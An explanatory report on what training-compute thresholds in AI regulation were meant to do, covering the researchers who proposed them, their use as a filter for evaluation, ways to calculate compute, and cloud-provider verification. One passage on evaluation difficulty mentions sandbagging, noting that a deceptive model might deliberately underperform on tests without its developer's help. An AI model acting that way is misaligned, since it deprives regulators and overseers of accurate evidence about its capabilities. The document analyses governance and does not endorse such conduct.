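# What training-compute thresholds were meant to do, according to the researchers who proposed them

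## What a training-compute threshold is and who proposed it

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to an artificial-intelligence model only if training it took more than a set amount of computation. The developer of such a model must meet extra requirements, such as reporting to a government or running safety tests. Since 2023 such rules have appeared in an American executive order, the European Union's AI Act and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

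The case for these thresholds came largely from a small circle of AI governance researchers, who meant them to serve four purposes. A threshold would be an initial filter, an easy first test to pick out models for more thorough examination. It would apply before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model itself. It would cover only developers with a great deal of money, leaving out start-ups and universities. And it would identify the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, known as frontier models. None of these purposes requires compute (computing power) to be an accurate measure of how dangerous a model is, though the filter would be useless if the two were unrelated.

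### Training compute

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data, often text, through it and adjusting its internal numbers slightly at each step so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one basic calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

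FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit engineers use to rate chips. In their 2025 law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, makes the same point with a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, running for a week. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so the total is about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A chip half as fast would reach the same training compute in two weeks.

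The thresholds used in regulation are far larger. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 of those chip-weeks, or 100,000 A100s running at their peak rate for more than five weeks.

Heim would prefer laws to use the term "operations" instead of FLOP. Most AI training today uses floating-point numbers, but that could change, and a rule that covers only floating-point operations could then miss training that uses other kinds of arithmetic. He keeps FLOP as the everyday unit for an amount of compute because it is harder to mistake for a speed.

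Training compute leaves out inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, used 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and uses 3 × 10^11 for a single inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. A popular model can still use more compute for inference than it did in training because so many people use it. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the main large training run. They omit the trial runs before it and the smaller post-training that refines the model afterwards. How regulators should count training compute is disputed.

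Scaling laws are measured patterns in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute, size and amount of data grow together. They made compute interesting to regulators because it is a single number, available early, that tends to rise with a model's capabilities.

### Models and clusters

The phrase "compute threshold" can refer to a rule about models or a rule about computing clusters, which are large groups of chips linked to work as one machine. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained both. The first rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the second applied to clusters housed in a single data centre, with performance above 10^20 operations per second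 and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The model threshold is a total number of operations, and the cluster threshold is a speed. A company with a large enough cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whatever it used the cluster for. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, so the cluster rule covered machines capable of producing a model that fell under the model rule. Heim uses the term "training compute threshold" only for the model rule and points out that the cluster rule concerns infrastructure and is not directly tied to any training run.

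Compute thresholds also differ from risk thresholds and capability thresholds, which come up in the same debates, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, an AI company, built its 2023 safety policy on capability thresholds. A compute threshold is a number of operations, which does not by itself determine how much harm a society should accept.

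### The proposals

The idea predates the main research papers. Pistillo and colleagues trace it to May 2023, when Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute", as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Three days later, Microsoft described a compute threshold as possibly "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate.

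In July came Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that later authors regularly cite as a source of the approach. Its first author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The other 23 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, a law firm, think tanks and several universities. They asked for three things:

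- a process for setting safety standards for frontier developers
- registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what those developers are doing
- ways to make developers comply, which might extend to enforcement powers or licences

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They acknowledge that this definition is too imprecise for a statute, and in an appendix they discuss ways to make it workable. One is to treat any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. Another is to regulate only models likely to outperform the best ones that testing has already shown to be safe. They see drawbacks in both and write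 that "we do not have a definite recommendation". The paper gives the 10^26 figure, which later became a standard, only as an illustration. It also suggests using that figure as a blanket exemption, so that anyone training a model with less compute can be sure the rules do not apply.

The paper carries a notice that being listed as an author does not mean that the author or the author's employer endorses all its claims. The notice matters because Sara Hooker, listed as an author under the research group Cohere For AI, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* a year later. The paper is best read as a set of options that a large and varied group thought worth discussing. Several of its authors also worked for companies that the rules would cover. Sastry and colleagues record critics' objections that one of the options, licences for frontier development,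 could create barriers to competition or let the industry capture its regulator.

Other proposals followed within months, with different uses for the threshold. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registries for large models, with inclusion based on size and capabilities. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a great deal of computing power, as banks do with their customers. On 30 October 2023, the executive order made 10^26 operations an official threshold.

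Of the main proposals, only the one by Anderljung and colleagues came before the order. The rest appeared when a threshold already existed, so they explain and defend a policy as well as propose one. This affects how much they can show about the original intention.

Sastry and colleagues published their paper on 14 February 2024. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, GovAI, the University of Cambridge and a dozen or so other institutions, and included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning. The paper covers more than thresholds. It gives four reasons why a government might use computing hardware to influence AI: large clusters are hard to hide, owners can refuse access to chips, computing power can be counted, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

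They say they are not prescribing specific policies. One mechanism they explore is requiring AI developers and cloud providers to report large-scale training compute, and a threshold would determine which runs count as large. They also warn about using thresholds as the sole basis for policy, since training compute is only a high-level proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what a model can do. In a disclaimer much like the earlier one, they state that they differ significantly over which mechanisms would be desirable.

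Heim's article followed on 5 April 2024, when he was at GovAI. He presents it as a summary of his current view, not an authoritative text, but it is more definite about the threshold's purpose than either of the large group papers. He wants the threshold to trigger further evaluation and scrutiny, and the results to decide what the developer must do. He does not want it to replace other regulation. For example, if someone builds a legal adviser on top of a frontier model and it harms a client, he thinks rules about that use should deal with the harm. Heim then developed the argument in a paper with Leonie Koessler, also of GovAI, which was revised in August 2024.

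Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Christoph Winter, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote an article on thresholds with Heim, who had by then moved to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. The article circulated in 2024 and appeared in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology* in 2025. They ask that a threshold serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and come with a mechanism for updating it.

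They also see uses that the earlier papers had not spelled out. Many policy proposals, whether for audits, monitoring after release or a pause in development, refer loosely to "advanced systems", and a compute figure could specify which systems those are. They suggest that even where no threshold exists, a court might consider training compute when deciding whether a developer could have foreseen a harm.

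In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described basing the level of scrutiny on training compute as the main emerging approach, citing Anderljung and colleagues and Heim and Koessler. The main proposals are less independent than they look. Heim is an author of every one after the first, which thanks him for feedback, and *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* share six authors. The papers are good evidence of what one connected group intended, but weaker evidence that different researchers reached the same conclusion independently.

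### Six features, four jobs

Heim's article and his joint paper with Koessler each list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator. Heim does not sort them by purpose, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Feature | What Heim means by it | Job it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | More compute goes with greater capabilities, and so with greater potential for harm | Initial filter; marking the most advanced models |
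| Easy to measure | One number, which a developer can work out from the model's design or from hardware records | Initial filter |
| Hard to circumvent | Cutting compute to escape the rule generally produces a weaker model | Initial filter |
| Known in advance | Developers can estimate it before training begins | Test before training |
| Open to outside checks | A cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the model | Initial filter |
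| Rises with cost | Ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much | Reaching only well-resourced developers |

Heim calls the first feature "perhaps the most controversial" of the six. The last three would hold even if the first did not, because a developer could still estimate compute in advance, a cloud provider could still check it, and training costs would still rise with it. Pistillo and colleagues list six properties that mostly overlap with these. Their list has no separate entry for circumvention, and it includes the fact that nobody can train a model without compute.

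The proposals left the number open to revision, but governments had to pick one. The American executive order set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10^25 FLOP.

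## Choosing which models get a closer look

In the researchers' proposals, a model whose training compute passes either threshold is investigated. Passing the threshold doesn't settle whether the model is safe or what should happen to it. Heim and Koessler worked out this design in the most detail, in their joint paper.

### Five questions and a rule

They divide the design of a regulation into five questions:

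1. Which risks should the regulation reduce?
2. Which models could create those risks?
3. Which metric can tell those models apart from the rest?
4. Where on that metric should the threshold lie?
5. What must the developer of a model above the threshold do?

A compute threshold provides only the metric and the number. The risk Heim and Koessler have in mind is large-scale harm to society from general-purpose models.

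Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Heim had several doubts about the lower threshold. Testing a protein model takes different methods from testing a chatbot, so duties written with chatbots in mind fit it badly. Many more organisations can afford 10^23 operations than 10^26, which makes the rule harder to enforce and spreads its costs more widely. Developers had already trained models above the threshold by April 2024, and a developer could avoid the rule by mixing in other data until biological data was no longer the main part. Heim expected general defences against disease, such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material, to do more.

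The choice of threshold depends on what regulators think of existing models. According to Heim, 10^25 operations suits regulators who believe that models like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, need oversight, while 10^26 suits those who see no serious concern in any existing model and want to hear about the next generation. Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, by as much as if they had trained it with 5 to 20 times more compute. Heim therefore advises regulators to judge existing models in their improved form and to leave a safety margin.

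Heim and Koessler argue that the better the metric, the more a regulator may ask of a developer. A crude metric should trigger only light duties that the regulator can easily withdraw, because it will often pick out harmless models whose developers will have to comply too. Notifying a regulator is a small burden for such a developer. A ban on releasing a finished model is a much larger one, and the company does not get the lost months back if the regulator later admits the mistake. A ban should therefore wait for evidence about the model itself.

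Heim is more comfortable relying on compute alone when the threshold is high and the burden is low. His example is the identity checks that he and Janet Egan proposed for cloud customers.

Thorough evaluations take so much work that nobody wants to run them on every model, so regulators need a way to choose which ones to test. Yet exceeding the compute threshold is enough by itself to oblige a developer to run these evaluations. This burden is light only compared with the cost of training the largest models, which is tens of millions of dollars or more. A regulator who set the threshold much lower could no longer use that comparison to justify the requirement.

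Heim and Koessler name two purposes for the arrangement. It lets regulators learn that a potentially risky model is on its way, and later what its developer has found out about it. It also makes companies invest in understanding the risks of their own models, which they might otherwise put off. Neither purpose requires regulators to know beforehand which models are dangerous.

### One model from plan to release

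Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model in a country with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Before training starts, its engineers estimate from the model's design and the amount of training data that training will take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would still be over the threshold if their estimate were off by 10 or 20 per cent.

The company notifies the regulator before it has a finished model or test results, and it may go ahead with training. The regulator then knows who is building the model and roughly when to expect it.

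A regulator may require strong cybersecurity from the start, before the model is tested, because a thief who copies the model during training has it for good. Heim and Koessler treat such measures as precautions that the regulator should drop if they prove unnecessary.

Testers next evaluate the model's capabilities, during training and again afterwards, mainly through benchmarking and red-teaming. In benchmarking, they run the model on a standard set of tasks and get a score they can compare with other models' scores. In red-teaming, experts try to make the model do harmful things, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon.

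The test results feed into a risk assessment, which estimates how likely harm is and how serious it would be. Two models with the same capabilities can carry different risks, because risk also depends on whether a capability helps defenders as much as attackers, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society can protect itself. Heim and Koessler call risk estimates the ideal metric for deciding on safeguards, but in 2024 they found the estimates too immature to rely on alone and wanted regulators to weigh them alongside other evidence.

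If testers find that the model can plan and carry out serious cyberattacks, the company must add safeguards that fit the finding, such as limits on who can use those abilities. If they find nothing of concern, the special duties no longer apply in Heim's scheme, and the model is subject to the same general and sector-specific laws as one that never reached the threshold. In both cases the company keeps watching for incidents after release and revises its risk estimate. Heim and Koessler want it to withdraw the model if incidents of a certain kind or number occur.

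Customers will later fine-tune the model for their own uses. Heim would not put each fine-tuned version through the filter again, because customers fine-tune the same model many times and every version would need its own report. He would ask for extra reports only when there is another reason, such as the kind of data a customer used. In April 2024 he added that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, or up to 10 per cent in the largest case he knew of. This second argument weakens as developers use more compute after pre-training.

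### Why compute comes before testing

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in September 2024, he asked whether the threshold for regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI news publication Transformer, replied that regulators need both compute thresholds and direct tests for danger. They should restrict a model only if tests show that it is dangerous, but they need a way to choose which models to test. Otherwise every new model would need expensive evaluations, including thousands of models that foreseeably pose no risk.

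Heim and Koessler wanted to show that compute should be the filter for deciding which models get a closer look, so they rated eleven possible metrics on the features that make compute useful to a regulator. The metrics included effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and parameter count, which is the number of internal values adjusted in training.

| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Risk estimates | Effective compute | Parameter count |
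|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High | Medium to high | Low to medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Measurable before training | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside verification | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |

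Three of the other four metrics in the table score better than compute on risk, though Heim himself had rated compute a little higher, at "medium to high", four months earlier. Compute ranks first or ties for first on everything else. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, which they call a first pass, and some look generous to the other metrics. For instance, capability evaluations get a "medium" for ease of measurement, although the text describes them as very challenging.

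The text gives several reasons for that difficulty. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce large differences in a model's answers. Researchers disagree about what a good test is, and for mathematics alone they use at least three competing benchmarks. Testers can show that a model has a capability by getting the model to use it, but if they fail, they may only have asked in the wrong way. Pistillo and colleagues add that test questions sometimes turn up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable.

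A developer can also cheat on tests by choosing ones that suit it, or by building a model that does badly on a benchmark but well on the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Heim and Koessler note that a deceptive model might do it without its developer's help. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold is less attractive, because developers already have strong financial reasons to use no more than they need.

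A developer might hide its compute by splitting a training run among several cloud providers, so that none of them sees a total above the threshold. Heim thinks this would be impractical if the threshold sits just above the compute used for current models. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times the compute of the last one, so the developer would have to use more than ten providers, each with many spare chips, without any of them noticing. Pistillo and colleagues also report a concern that a company could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, which adding up the compute of a single training run would not reveal.

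Researchers disagree about how easily outsiders can verify training compute. Heim and Koessler rate it as highly verifiable because cloud providers can see their customers' usage. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that an outsider with access to a model can repeat a test and check the result, while checking the compute may require a way to monitor the developer's machines. Both views can be right, because compute is easy to check when a developer rents its chips and much harder when it trains in its own data centres, where no outside company keeps records of use. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against leaving the check to the developer. When New York let regulated companies decide whether an earlier AI rule applied to them, many did not comply.

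Effective compute seems to keep the convenience of compute while tracking capability more closely. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the new methods counts as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. But someone has to choose how to measure performance. Heim and Koessler point out that if regulators choose prediction error, effective compute tracks risk no better than raw compute, and if they choose a benchmark, it has all the benchmark's faults. Effective compute can be calculated only after training, and publishing it could reveal how far a company's algorithms have advanced. Heim and Koessler consider it very promising for the future, but in 2024 they recommended it only for use inside companies.

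Parameter counts are as easy to obtain as training compute but less informative. Mixture-of-experts designs add many parameters without a matching gain in ability, developers can remove parameters from a finished model with little loss, and a model that nobody has trained is harmless however many parameters it has.

Compute has another advantage over tests, which cover only the dangers that the testers thought of. A large training run is a sign that a great deal of work went into the model, and Heim takes this as a reason for caution about abilities that nobody has looked for yet. He regards the bluntness of the metric as a benefit because it complements more specific tests.

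Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position. Most of them work at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and they are further from the original group than the other researchers discussed so far, although Markus Anderljung reviewed their draft. They advise against using training compute alone and doubt whether lawmakers should use it at all. If lawmakers do, they think it may work best as an easily applied first screen for developers who deserve more scrutiny. Government institutes in the United States and Britain were testing models before release by 2024, but Bommasani and colleagues had a stronger alternative in mind than was available then. They left open which risk evaluations were reliable enough to base a rule on.

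### What the filter saves and what it misses

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a threshold's usefulness depends on the link between compute and danger. Suppose developers release 1,000 new models in a year, 20 of them above the threshold. Three of the 1,000 are dangerous, two above the threshold and one below it. Tests detect a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 5 per cent of the time.

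| | Test every model | Test only models above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 1,000 | 20 |
| Dangerous models among them | 3 | 2 |
| Dangerous models detected, on average | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| False alarms, on average | 50 | 1 |
| Dangerous models undetected, on average | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The filter removes 980 evaluations, or 98 per cent of the work, and two of the three dangerous models still get tested. A random choice of 20 models would include a dangerous one in only about one such year in 17. The filter does better only because the example assumes that dangerous models are far more common above the threshold than below it. How closely compute tracks risk in reality is a separate dispute.

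Testing every model produces many false alarms. About 52 models fail and only two or three of them are dangerous, so officials have to investigate some 50 harmless ones, whose developers may face restrictions in the meantime. With the filter, only two or three models fail, and most of those are dangerous. That is a considerable gain under a rule that allows heavy duties only on good evidence. The tests are no more accurate, but dangerous models are more common in the group being tested.

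The filter misses any dangerous model below the compute threshold. Finding one such model would take 980 more evaluations, which would cost $196 million at an invented price of $200,000 each, and there would still be a one-in-five chance of overlooking it. That money is probably better spent elsewhere if the model would help people commit fraud, but it is worth spending if the model would help someone start a pandemic. The case for the filter therefore gets weaker as the feared harm gets worse, which is awkward for a policy aimed at large-scale harm.

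A defender can answer that money is not the only limit. Thorough testing requires specialists, and if the same few people had to test 1,000 models, they would test each one less carefully, including the two above the threshold. Transformer's piece accepts that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that the threshold misses, but argues that the burden on developers would not be worth it. That judgement suits the "anticipated" risks the piece focuses on, which are capabilities that no model has yet and that the next, larger models may be the first to show. A danger that first appears in the largest models will appear above the threshold. Smaller models may acquire it later, as methods improve, but the article explicitly leaves that problem aside.

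In practice nobody would know the numbers in the table. Officials who test only models above the line can count the dangerous ones they find but not the ones they miss. They could check by testing a random sample from below the line. But if only one of 980 models there were dangerous, a sample of 50 would include it about one time in 20, so finding none would be weak evidence that none existed.

Several proposals give regulators another way to regulate such a model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a capability evaluation could bring a model under the rules even if its compute is low, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate individual models in this way. Heim and Koessler mention adding the number of users as a criterion, which would bring in small models that are very widely used. These routes help once somebody has noticed the model, but user numbers are available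 only after release, which is too late to prevent some irreversible harms.

### Precedents in other fields

Heim and Koessler point to three existing rules to show that this kind of filter is ordinary practice. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including a duty to assess the risks their services create. The US Environmental Protection Agency screens contaminants with a quick first comparison to find the cases that need closer study. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before handling personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, and it lists large-scale use of sensitive data as one such case.

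In all three, something that officials can establish fairly easily leads to a closer examination, which deals with the harder question. The contaminant screen is the closest match to compute, because its first reading stands in for a danger that takes longer to assess. The GDPR sets no number, so organisations have to decide for themselves what counts as large scale, which leaves room for uncertainty that a fixed amount of compute avoids.

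The Digital Services Act is a less close comparison. A platform's failures are more serious when it has more users, because they reach more people. Training compute does no harm in itself and matters only as evidence about the model.

Heim's earlier article had a longer, more casual list of thresholds, including the weight of cars and drones, the height of buildings, speed limits and the distance that boats must keep from whales. Some of these are not filters. A driver above the speed limit has already broken the law, and no one needs to ask whether the driving was dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues give a similar case from American consumer law, which limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Lead is itself the hazard, so measuring it can be enough to decide whether a product is allowed. These examples show that laws often use imperfect numbers, but they do not support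 the idea of a number that leads only to closer scrutiny.

### Whether a filter hardens into a category

The Digital Services Act also illustrates an objection to the whole design. The law defines very large platforms by their number of users, so a platform has the extra duties even if its risk assessment finds no problems. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, another of Bommasani and colleagues' examples, likewise count as systemically important because of their size. A compute threshold could also become a fixed classification. Once a statute defines a class of "covered models", lawmakers can easily attach new duties to it, and the public may come to treat a threshold meant only to select models for scrutiny as a judgment that every model above it is dangerous and every model below it is safe.

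Pistillo and colleagues report that some definitions used to regulate emerging technologies have become useless or even counterproductive when regulators were slow to update them. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "ossification" and want regulators to have the power to change the threshold or replace the metric altogether.

Heim and Koessler reply that developers should be able to contest how their models are classified, and that regulators should revise the threshold regularly. The EU's AI Act allows some challenges, because it only presumes that a model above its threshold has high-impact capabilities. Regulators impose duties on large models because those models might be dangerous, so the threshold should generally rise as regulators learn which ones are not, although better algorithms may be a reason to lower it. Transformer's piece describes how revision could work. Leading models tend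 to arrive in waves of similar size, so a regulator can set the threshold between the current wave and the next, test the new models when they come, and raise the threshold again if they prove harmless.

Updating the threshold quickly enough is difficult. Heim and Koessler would have regulators check at least every couple of months whether it needs to change, but American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they can change a rule. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress let the agency change the number first and take comments afterwards. They also cite a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work. All the agencies surveyed said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a fixed interval for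 them, which was measured in years. The American threshold never went through such a process, because President Trump revoked the order first.

Even with faster procedures, regulators would still have difficulty getting the evidence they need to release a model from its duties. Both replies rely on regulators being able to conclude that a model, or a whole generation of models, is harmless, and Heim and Koessler single out proving that a capability is absent as especially difficult for evaluations. A cautious official can always say that the testers may have missed something, and will attract more blame for exempting a dangerous model than for continuing to regulate a harmless one. To prevent precautions from becoming permanent by default, regulators would have to decide in advance how much testing without a worrying result is enough.

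## Knowing before training whether a rule applies

Some of the duties that the researchers had in mind start before a model exists and can be tested. In an appendix on how a law might define frontier models, Anderljung and colleagues therefore ask that a developer be able to tell, before building a model, whether the rules will cover it. A definition could refer to what goes into training, such as data, algorithms and compute, but should not depend on the finished model's abilities or test scores.

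Protecting a model against theft is the clearest example of a duty that starts early. Heim and Koessler want strong cybersecurity from the start of a very large training run, which is possible only if the developer knows by then that the run will be very large. Anderljung and colleagues add practices that can't be left until after training, such as assessing a model's risks before training it and avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

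Another reason is legal. Anderljung and colleagues cite a list of qualities that a legal definition should have, including that people can clearly and easily determine whether a case falls under it. If companies had to register models before training them, but only those that later turned out to be dangerous, a company could break the rule with no way of knowing that it applied.

This requirement counts against the other main definition in the same appendix, which would cover only models likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. To apply that definition, officials would have to predict a model's performance from its plans. A planned model might use less compute and data than the safe one and still surpass it because of a better algorithm. The details needed to judge this are commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

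Developers can estimate compute from their plans, though not perfectly. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the final figure is unknown until the run ends, but note that developers plan it carefully for technical and financial reasons. EU lawmakers make a similar argument in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the AI Act. They reason that companies allocate computing resources in advance and so know before training is complete whether they will pass the threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks developers to make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins.

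To tell before training whether a rule applies, a developer must know whether the model will be general-purpose as well as how much compute training will use. Anderljung and colleagues found no fully satisfying definition of "general-purpose". They suggested looking at how broad the training data is, or listing designs and behaviours that would mark a planned model as general. The European Commission took a similar approach, and normally treats a model as general-purpose if training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A developer knows before training what kind of output its model will produce.

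The exceptions do depend on what the finished model can do. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech formally meets the Commission's test, but it is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else competently. Such cases probably matter little at 10^25 FLOP, since few companies would spend that much on a model with a single narrow skill.

### Two ways to calculate the total

A developer can work out training compute from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

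compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on average. It falls well short of 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and the company expects 35 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the chips would together perform 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and just over a quarter of 10^26. The run would pass the lower threshold on its thirty-fourth day and have to continue for about 331 days to reach the higher one.

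The second method needs no information about chips. For many large language models,

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training performs for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter, takes about four.

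*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the total that Meta reports. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore above the EU threshold and below 10^26 FLOP.

Meta also disclosed that training took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, so the two methods can be compared. At the H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, those hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The hardware method matches the other result if utilisation, the chips' average speed as a share of their peak, was about 35 per cent. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its own examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25. A developer that forgot about utilisation would conclude that the model had passed 10^26. Before a run, the developer has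 to guess utilisation, probably from experience with earlier runs.

The model method has a different weakness in that the Commission offers its formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its mixture-of-experts model V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token, and that it pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With only the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and with all of them it gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

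A developer also has to decide how much data it will use, because a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. One of the small models that the Commission lists without naming has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

Developers may use either method, or any other, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. Heim and Koessler were similarly flexible about the choice of method. The Commission allows the 30 per cent margin partly because developers make some estimates before training is complete. An error of that size matters only near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run estimated at less than about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP cannot exceed the threshold, and one estimated at more than about 1.4 × 10^25 cannot fall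 below it. The compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a developer would pass through the range between those two figures in five or six months.

### What a cloud provider can confirm

The developer does these calculations itself and may prefer a low answer. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer scientist at the University of Chester. None has set up an independent technical means of checking the figures.

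Companies that rent out chips could provide a partial check. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require bank-style identity checks ("know your customer" rules) for anyone renting more than a set amount of compute. Providers would also keep records and report customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile. They already bill by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into total operations.

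Egan and Heim wanted their proposal to do more than check developers' calculations. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but in 2023 no rule stopped a Chinese company from renting the same chips through the cloud. They preferred monitoring such rentals to banning them, because a cloud provider can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while a seller cannot take back an exported chip. They also thought providers could serve as a "natural checkpoint" if a government later attached safety rules to a compute threshold.

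Providers could warn of a run before it passes the threshold. In the scheme Ansari describes, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets alerts at fixed fractions of the threshold. A regulator could then learn of a very large run while it was still under way, even if the developer had reported nothing.

In the earlier example of a 90-day run, the provider would have billed the customer for 21.6 million chip-hours. At peak speed, that is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the most the run could have used. The provider could therefore say with confidence that the customer had not reached 10^26. The customer would have passed 10^25 unless the chips averaged less than 13 per cent of their peak speed, which is unlikely for a company paying for 10,000 of them.

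A bill does not show whether the customer used the chips to train one model, train ten, answer users' questions or simulate the climate. Researchers have built programs that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports that these have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. He adds that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work, and that their accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Electricity use is a still cruder sign, because a data centre's meter cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy scientific computing. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

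The largest gap remains the developers' own data centres. Egan and Heim thought it might be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own compute use as providers would, but left the details to further research. Without outside inspection, this would be another form of self-reporting.

In principle, chips could measure the compute used in training. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner is dishonest, because they are meant for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, regulators will depend on developers' own figures.

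### Which operations count

Everything so far assumes agreement on what to add up. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed, and they recommended counting only the large pre-training run. They gave three reasons:

- Scaling laws cover only pre-training compute, so there was no empirical basis for a threshold that included later stages.
- Later stages were small, usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute and at most about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model at about 200 per cent.
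- Counting them would be impractical, because customers fine-tune the same model so often.

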